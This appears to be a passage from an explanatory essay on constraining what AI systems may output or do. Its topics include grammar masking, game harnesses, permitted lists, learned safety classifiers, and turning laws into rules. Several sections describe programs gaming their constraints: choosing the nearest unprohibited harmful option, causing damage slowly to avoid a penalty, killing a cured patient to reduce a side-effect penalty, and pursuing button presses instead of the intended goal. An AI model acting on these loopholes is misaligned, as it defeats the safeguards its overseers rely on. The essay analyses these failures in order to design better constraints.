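| SHIM (logistic regression) | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM (small neural network) | 0.035 | 3.64 |

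The simpler version of SHIM was faster than masking, probably because it avoided beginnings that force a long ending. The comparison disadvantages ASAp, which had only 100 samples per grammar instead of 2,000, although ASAp took about 84 minutes to generate a single text with a full grammar for database queries. Özgü and colleagues also tried four database queries. The simpler SHIM was closer to the target than masking on three of them, but further away on the one that combined several tables.

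The divergence covers only legal texts that the language model produced without the mask. In Park and colleagues' example, the model would almost never write 00000 that way, so the divergence would leave out the text that masking makes too common. It may therefore understate the harm from masking. SHIM also needs legal examples to learn from, and if only 0.4% of texts written without the mask are legal, 1,000 such texts would include only about four legal ones.

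Özgü and colleagues mention two other recent samplers. A Markov chain method, which repeatedly revises a text, took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per legal text. CARS, which stores illegal beginnings and rejects them in later attempts, took about four times as long to return its first legal text and rejected roughly half of its attempts.

*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the language model instead of the sampler. It keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning and bases the reward on the complete text, so the model can learn to avoid first tokens that leave only poor legal endings. A second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its original version. Because the method aims for a high reward, the trained model need not match the original model's distribution over legal texts.

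### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Park and colleagues argue that masking can hinder a model's abilities, and use binary strings to show how. In Loula and colleagues' tests, however, masking raised the score on all three tasks that used it, though the improvements were small. These findings are compatible because a mask helps when the model would otherwise make syntax errors, but does harm when the legal set contains beginnings that look attractive but have only poor endings. Which effect is larger depends on the grammar and the model.

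Neither experiment settles whether a format harms reasoning, because both used tasks in which the output is a formal expression. Language models often solve a problem by writing out the steps before the answer. If the format allows only the answer, the model can't write those steps. Conditioning, however accurate, doesn't help, because no legal text contains them. The designer can avoid the problem by letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the final answer, or by including a field for reasoning before the field for the answer.

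The order of the fields matters for the same reason. If the answer comes first, the model must generate it before any explanation. Comparing this format with free text can't show that masking itself is harmful, because the results also reflect the loss of written reasoning before the answer.

### Illegal moves by language-model agents

When a language model plays a game, its moves have to be legal as well as grammatical. "Knight to f3" is always a grammatical chess move, but it is legal only in some positions. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash in a chess competition between language models. Gemini-2.5-Flash is a small model from 2025, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

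People often write code around a model, called a harness, to catch illegal moves. Lou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash write its own harness, with one function that proposes moves and another that checks whether a move is legal. The system ran the code in the game, collected up to five failures at a time and asked the model to revise the code. It kept several versions and chose which to improve next based on how often their moves were legal. This took 14.5 rounds of revision on average and 64 for chess.

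The finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games, each tested with ten runs of up to 1,000 steps. The collection leaves out games with free conversation. Test runs also can't prove that the code handles every position, because rare rules, such as en passant captures in chess, might not come up.

During play, the language model proposes a move and the code checks whether it is legal. If it is illegal, the code adds a warning to the model's input and samples another move. Without the warning, this would be rejection sampling for a single move, which leaves the relative odds of the legal moves unchanged. Because the warning is part of the input, it can also change those odds.

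Across 16 two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its harness won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%. Gemini-2.5-Pro played without a harness, so these results don't show which model chooses better among legal moves. Across 16 single-player games, the harness raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Lou and colleagues also had the model write a program that chooses moves without using a language model during play. It earned an average reward of 0.870 on the single-player games, slightly more than the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. Running GPT-5.2 in these tests, with and without that reasoning, cost about 640 dollars, while running the program cost almost nothing. The designer can also read the program's code to see how it responds when the set of legal moves changes.

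Checking each move is enough in chess because the rules define the result when a player has no legal move. If the king is in check, the player loses, and otherwise the game is a draw. An agent that books travel or edits files has no such rule unless its designer writes one. For example, it may legally delete an old file and then lack permission to create the replacement. A harness that checks only the next action would allow the deletion, so the designer has to check in advance that the agent can complete the whole sequence.

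## Where the legal set comes from, and what happens when it is wrong

All the constructions so far assume that the designer has the right legal set L. In practice somebody has to specify L, usually without looking at every option, and may permit something harmful or forbid something useful. How much such an error matters depends on the optimiser.

### Lists, rules and classifiers

The designer can list the permitted options (a whitelist), or list the prohibited ones and permit the rest (a blacklist). A formal rule, such as "no rent above 2,000 euros", also covers options nobody has listed. So does a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell legal options from illegal ones.

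If the designer knows every option in X, a list of the permitted options and a list of the prohibited ones are equivalent, because each determines the other. They differ when X contains options that nobody considered. Suppose a coding agent can run 50 commands, and its designer reviews them all and prohibits 5. Somebody then installs a package that adds 20 more. A list of the 45 permitted commands excludes the new ones until somebody reviews them, but a list of the 5 prohibited commands lets the agent run all 20.

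| Specification | Status of an option nobody considered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | Illegal | Useful options are missing |
| Prohibited list | Legal | Harmful options are missing |
| Formal rule | Depends on the wording | The wording doesn't match the purpose |
| Learned classifier | Depends on which examples it resembles | Unfamiliar options get the wrong label |

### Listing permitted effects

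The real world offers too many actions to list. In the 2018 forum post *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout proposes listing permitted effects instead. The program divides the world into objects and keeps probabilities for what each one is. When its actions change these probabilities, it receives a penalty proportional to the change, unless the change is on the list. The designer builds the list by showing the program examples of acceptable changes.

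For example, suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.95 to an object being a vase and 0.05 to it being a heap of shards. It then knocks the object over, and the two probabilities swap. The penalty is proportional to the probability that moved from "vase" to "shards", which is 0.9. The list specifies the direction of each change, so the designer can permit turning shards into a vase without permitting the reverse.

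TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where the reward depended only on reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary Q-learning program broke more than 80 vases. With the list, the program completed every world without a side effect, even with a reasonable amount of noise in its perception. The simulation supplied the division into objects, so the test didn't show whether a program could learn to make that division itself.

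A program with an incomplete list of this kind misses opportunities but is supposed to be safe. It is safe only if the object categories capture the harm. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive erases the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so there is no penalty. A program that treats small changes in its beliefs as noise could also avoid the penalty by causing damage slowly.

Critics in the comments were more worried about what TurnTrout calls clinginess. The penalty applies to any unlisted change in the world, including changes other people make, so a capable program could reduce its penalty by preventing people from changing anything. One commenter objected that the safeguard gives bad aims to a program that already has the right ones.

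Another commenter suggested penalising only changes that wouldn't have happened if the program had done nothing. But this would also penalise changes that people make because of what the program did. If it cures a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient goes on to cause many changes that aren't on the list. The program might therefore collect its reward for the cure and then kill the patient, which would bring the world closer to how it would have been if the program had done nothing.

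A list of permitted actions avoids this problem because it covers only the program's own conduct. However, a permitted action can have harmful effects that nobody foresaw when they listed it.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose there are 1,000 legal and 1,000 illegal actions, and every illegal action has a higher reward than every legal one. A classifier permits all the legal actions but has an independent 1% chance of permitting each illegal one. On average it makes 10 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, so it is 99.5% accurate.

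Argmax picks a legal action only if the classifier makes no mistakes. If the classifier is 99% accurate on each of 1,000 independent judgements, the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Otherwise, it classifies at least one illegal action as legal, and argmax picks the highest-scoring of these.

Now suppose exactly 10 illegal actions get through, so the optimiser has 1,010 to choose from.

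| Choice among the 1,010 permitted actions | Chance of an illegal action |
|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 1.0% |
| Quantiliser, best tenth | 9.9% |
| Quantiliser, best hundredth | 99% |
| Argmax | 100% |

The quantiliser over the best tenth draws from 101 actions, of which 10 are illegal. Its risk of picking an illegal action is ten times that of a random draw, which is the most its general guarantee allows.

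Even a large improvement in the classifier may not keep argmax to legal actions. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, argmax still picks an illegal action 63% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the classifier must wrongly permit no more than about one illegal action in 100,000. If the number of tempting illegal actions were larger, the error rate would have to be lower still. The designer therefore can't tell from a classifier's accuracy alone whether it is good enough.

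Wrongly forbidding a legal action usually does less harm than wrongly allowing an illegal one. If the classifier forbids the best legal action, argmax takes the second best, which may be nearly as good. But for some optimisers, a wrongly allowed option can do harm without being chosen. If an eligibility list wrongly includes Charlie, his low score may again lead the better-than-average professor to pick Bob.

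### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers often respond to a maximiser's bad choice by prohibiting it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the maximiser will then tend to choose the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. Similar options are likely to share the features that made the first one attractive.

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers add penalties to a program that tries to make people happy, and each penalty works until the program discovers more options. The program starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise the other known drugs, and it plans to invent a new one. After they prohibit it from giving people any drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay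 people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the program has to choose options for their consequences, or search in some other way that leads from a blocked option to a similar one. A constant optimiser, which always returns the same plan, has no second choice. Second, the domain has to be too complicated for the designer to check every neighbouring option. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who forbids the centre can confirm that no other square works almost like it. Third, the designer must be unable to define exactly what counts as a good result. Chess is complicated, but its rules define a win, so a chess program doesn't need endless corrections to its goal.

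A complete list of permitted actions isn't vulnerable in the same way. If a program may only sort files, tell jokes and take out the rubbish, giving people cocaine isn't an option, even if nobody thought to prohibit it. Arbital therefore recommends that AI systems choose among actively approved strategies rather than among everything that nobody has prohibited.

A single entry on a permitted list can cover a vast number of actions. "Tell jokes" covers every possible joke, including one that persuades the listener to try heroin. A maximiser confined to jokes will search for the one with the highest payoff, and that joke could be harmful. The list offers full protection only if its entries are narrow enough for someone to check everything they permit.

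In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal while penalising known bad solutions looks hopeless, but doubts that reasonable people would build such a system. He thinks the problem is more general, because any explicit stand-in for what people value is likely to fail when a system maximises it. He proposes building a system that doesn't maximise an explicitly defined goal, which means changing the optimiser instead of repairing the legal set.

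### Learning a rule from prohibitions

A program could also treat each prohibition as an example of a wider rule. In the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and the pattern repeats with other colours. The post suggests that the robot should infer from the first few prohibitions that it shouldn't break any vases. More ambitiously, the robot might learn from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it shouldn't imprison children.

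One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. If people reward a program by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may be a simpler rule that fits the evidence than the one they had in mind. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

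Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes learning a permitted set that is simple and as small as possible. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also permits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower and therefore safer, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it permits nothing new.

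The same problem arises if we show a program five burritos and ask it to make a sixth. Without a poisoned burrito among the negative examples, the simplest rule that fits the examples may permit poison. If we add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, the rule may still permit ricin. A conservative rule would stay close to the five good burritos, none of which was poisonous, so nobody would have to list the poisons. The rule would have to describe the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

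A commenter on the article suggests using an ordinary classifier that treats wrongly permitting an option as 100 times as bad as wrongly forbidding one. If p is the probability that an option is illegal, permitting it has an expected loss of 100p and forbidding it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore permit the option only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%.

This reduces the number of errors but doesn't stop a maximiser from finding those that remain. Arbital warns that even a narrow concept may include dangerous instances, and that strong optimisation may find them. It suggests having the program flag unusual steps in its plans and ask a person before taking them.

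### Learning the legal set by trying actions

Sometimes a precise test of legality exists but is too slow to run on every action in advance. A program refining the design of a building, for example, may need a long simulation to check whether the structure is still sound after each change. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies how a program can learn the action mask while it works.

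In the model, each episode lasts up to H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A known list of d features, φ(s, a), describes each action a in state s. The action is legal if its score, the inner product of φ(s, a) and an unknown list of d weights, u*, is positive. Trying an action reveals its exact score. If the action is illegal, the episode ends without further reward.

Each score gives an equation for the weights. Suppose d is 2. An action with features (1, 0) scores 0.3, so the first weight is 0.3. An action with features (1, 1) scores −0.2, so the second weight is −0.5. The program can now calculate the score of every other action without trying it. For instance, an action with features (3, 1) scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and is legal. In general, d scores are enough if none of the feature lists is a combination of the others.

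Reboul and colleagues' first algorithm keeps track of all the weights that fit the scores so far. In each episode it follows the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable of these. The regret R(T) is the reward lost over T episodes compared with the best legal policy, and the algorithm guarantees that its expected value satisfies

E[R(T)] ≤ H × min(T, d).

1. If the policy tries only actions that the program already knows to be legal, it loses nothing, because the program chose it by assuming the most favourable mask.
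2. If it tries an action of unknown legality, it may lose the whole episode, worth at most H, but it gains a new equation.
3. At most d equations can be new, so the program loses at most d episodes.

No algorithm can do much better on every problem. For any d of at least 2, there is a problem on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

(H/4) × min(T, d − 1)

for some choice of weights. The proof uses a state in which only one action is legal and nothing indicates which, so the program has to guess. With 10 steps, 16 features and at least 16 episodes, the worst-case regret is therefore at least 37.5 for any algorithm and at most 160 for this one. Neither figure grows if the program runs for longer.

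Legality is fixed and the program observes it exactly, so one attempt is enough to learn whether an action is legal. When rewards are noisy, a program that treats illegality as a low reward has to repeat an illegal action many times to learn the same thing. Suppose each illegal action incurs a penalty of 1 and the reward has a standard deviation of 5. After 100 attempts at the same action, the standard error of its average reward is still 0.5, half the size of the penalty.

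The worst-case bounds do not reflect large differences between problems. In one example, a program faces many doors, only one of which leads to the full reward of H. Some of the others lead into a corridor that gives almost as much reward and ends with another set of doors with the same features. The program can lose the whole reward by testing a door at the start, but at most 2 by testing one at the end of the corridor. The optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor, because any untried door at the start might lead to H. Reboul and colleagues' second algorithm weighs the reward it would give up against the chance of testing something new, so it can use the corridor.

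They also tested both algorithms on 1,000 random problems in which the mask changed slightly from one task to the next. Starting from the previous mask greatly reduced the regret of both, and the second algorithm did better than the first in all but the smallest problems. A designer whose rules change a little at a time could use the same approach.

The program learns by breaking the rules up to d times. This is harmless in a building simulator, where a violation is only a rejected design, so the model suits a simulator better than a court. The model also makes the strong assumption that the test returns an exact score. If the test returned only "legal" or "illegal", each attempt would give an inequality instead of an equation, and d attempts would generally not be enough.

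### Setting a probability of violation

If the designer can't specify L exactly, they can limit the probability of choosing an action outside it. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for any AI model. The model suggests actions, a separate classifier estimates whether each one is safe, and an optimiser picks the best action whose probability of violating a constraint is below a limit set by the user. If no action qualifies, the system takes a default action.

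The system calculates the probability with Bayes' rule. It first runs the classifier on test examples with known labels to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose it calls 1% of unsafe actions safe and 95% of safe actions safe, and the user estimates that 10% of all actions are unsafe. The probability that an action is unsafe when the classifier calls it safe is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0012.

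This would meet a limit of 1%. But if 90% of the actions were unsafe, the same classifier would give a probability of 8.7%. The user therefore has to estimate the share of unsafe actions among those the system will consider. A model that searches for high payoffs may propose far more unsafe actions than a typical model.

The guarantee also requires a default action that is always safe, and test examples that cover the range of real situations. It assumes that similar inputs produce similar classifier outputs, with a known limit on the difference. The system deliberately overestimates the risk by a margin based on that limit, because it may train and test the classifier on the same examples. The proof no longer applies if designers make this margin smaller than the theory requires. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers may do so in practice when they tune the margin.

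They also prove that the expected number of test examples needed is at most

A × α^(−2n),

where α is the largest acceptable error rate, n is the number of measurements that describe a situation, and A is a constant. Halving α multiplies this bound by 4ⁿ, which is about a million when n is 10. The bound shows that enough data will always do, but not that the amount is affordable.

The results were much better than this bound. In a simulation where a robot has to reach goals without entering hazard zones, the system had 10 million labelled examples. At its strictest setting, the robot entered a hazard zone 3 times in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 times for a program that was trained with a Lagrange multiplier and earned about the same reward. The optimiser's task was easy because it gave every action except the default the same value. The system removed the actions it judged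 unsafe and drew from the rest, without searching for the highest payoff among them.

In a test on language, a small model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the system chose among those it judged harmless or gave a standard refusal. The labels came from another model that scores harmfulness. Even if the guarantee held, it would only limit how often the system gave responses that the scoring model considered harmful, and that model could be wrong.

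### Laws as constraints

When L comes from the law, the designer has to turn legal language into a test that a program can apply. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by the information such a test would need. Most research on safe reinforcement learning covers only the first row of the table.

| Type of law | Example | What the test needs |
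|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Driving above 30 miles per hour in a town | The current state |
| Forbidden state that the program caused | A trading program contributing to a disorderly market | A model of cause and effect |
| Forbidden conduct | Careless driving | The recent history |
| Forbidden conduct with a result | Causing death by careless driving | The history and the cause of the result |
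| Steps towards a crime | Conspiracy | The history and the likely future |
| Conduct with a forbidden intention | Placing orders in order to cancel them | The program's aims |

Compliance with a law against causing an outcome is harder to test than compliance with a speed limit. A market can become disorderly while a trading program is running, even if the program didn't cause the disorder. A constraint that penalised every disorderly market would punish the program for other traders' behaviour and make learning less efficient. The test therefore has to estimate what the market would have done without the program.

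Engineers can write some rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "next". Ashton cites Alves, Dennis and Fisher, who encoded the rules for road junctions this way. But he knew of no such language that could also express intention.

Rules about intention are especially hard to impose on a program without knowing how it chooses. Suppose two trading programs place the same order and cancel it a second later. One cancels because the price has moved, while the other always planned to cancel, to mislead other traders. Only the second breaks the rule against spoofing. Whether an option is legal therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the option, so the legal set is not just a subset of X. An action mask or replacement map that uses only the actions and the state of the market cannot represent this rule.

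Ashton suggests that an agent directly intends a result if its action foreseeably causes the result and the agent desires it. The values a program has learned for each state are some evidence of what it desires. The designer could instead impose a stricter rule that doesn't depend on intention, such as a ban on cancelling any order within ten seconds of placing it. A simple mask could enforce that rule, but it would also block honest cancellations, and a spoofer could evade it by waiting eleven seconds.

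Vague legal terms create a similar difficulty. The law doesn't define careless driving by a minimum following distance, but a mask needs a definite test. If the designer chooses a gap of two seconds and a shorter gap saves time, a maximiser will drive exactly two seconds behind the car in front, even in fog. Arbital notes that businesses do something similar when the authorities outlaw a profitable practice, by moving to one that barely satisfies the letter of the law. A quantiliser or a satisficer is less likely to end up exactly on the boundary, so a designer who is unsure where the boundary is has more reason to avoid a maximiser.

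Laws can also conflict, leaving no option that satisfies all of them. Ashton suggests ranking the laws in such cases, much as the vehicle stuck in Dock Road has to rank its possible violations. Courts sometimes accept necessity as a defence, and some rules contain exceptions. For example, a driver generally may not cross a solid central line to overtake, but may cross it to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. A designer who encodes the rule without the exception creates a conflict that isn't in the law.

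### Enforcing the rules or training a program to respect them

A mask, a filter or Kim and colleagues' system enforces L from outside, so the program inside may still rank an illegal option highest and take it if the legality test fails. A designer can instead train the program not to choose illegal options even when they are available. Training doesn't require a separate legality test when the program runs, and it may work in cases that no list anticipated. It can also change the program's aims, which is an advantage for laws about intention. But the designer can't tell from the training process what the program has learned, and a program that behaves well on the training tasks may not behave well on others.

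One commenter on TurnTrout's proposal questions whether lists of permitted effects have any long-term use. The commenter argues that some tasks, such as making money or winning a war, can't be done without large side effects. A program needs a detailed understanding of which effects people would accept in order to do these tasks acceptably, and it could then handle simpler tasks without a list. TurnTrout replies that the designer may not know whether the program has the right aims, so an external limit is still useful as a backup.

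The value of a classifier as a backup to training depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose training makes a program avoid illegal actions in 99% of tasks, and the classifier blocks 99% of illegal actions. If the failures were independent and the program proposed only one action per task, an illegal action would get through in one task out of 10,000. But if the program behaves like argmax in the tasks where training failed, and 1,000 illegal actions score higher than any legal one, it will almost certainly find one that the classifier permits. The combined failure rate is then about one in 100, almost the same as with training alone.
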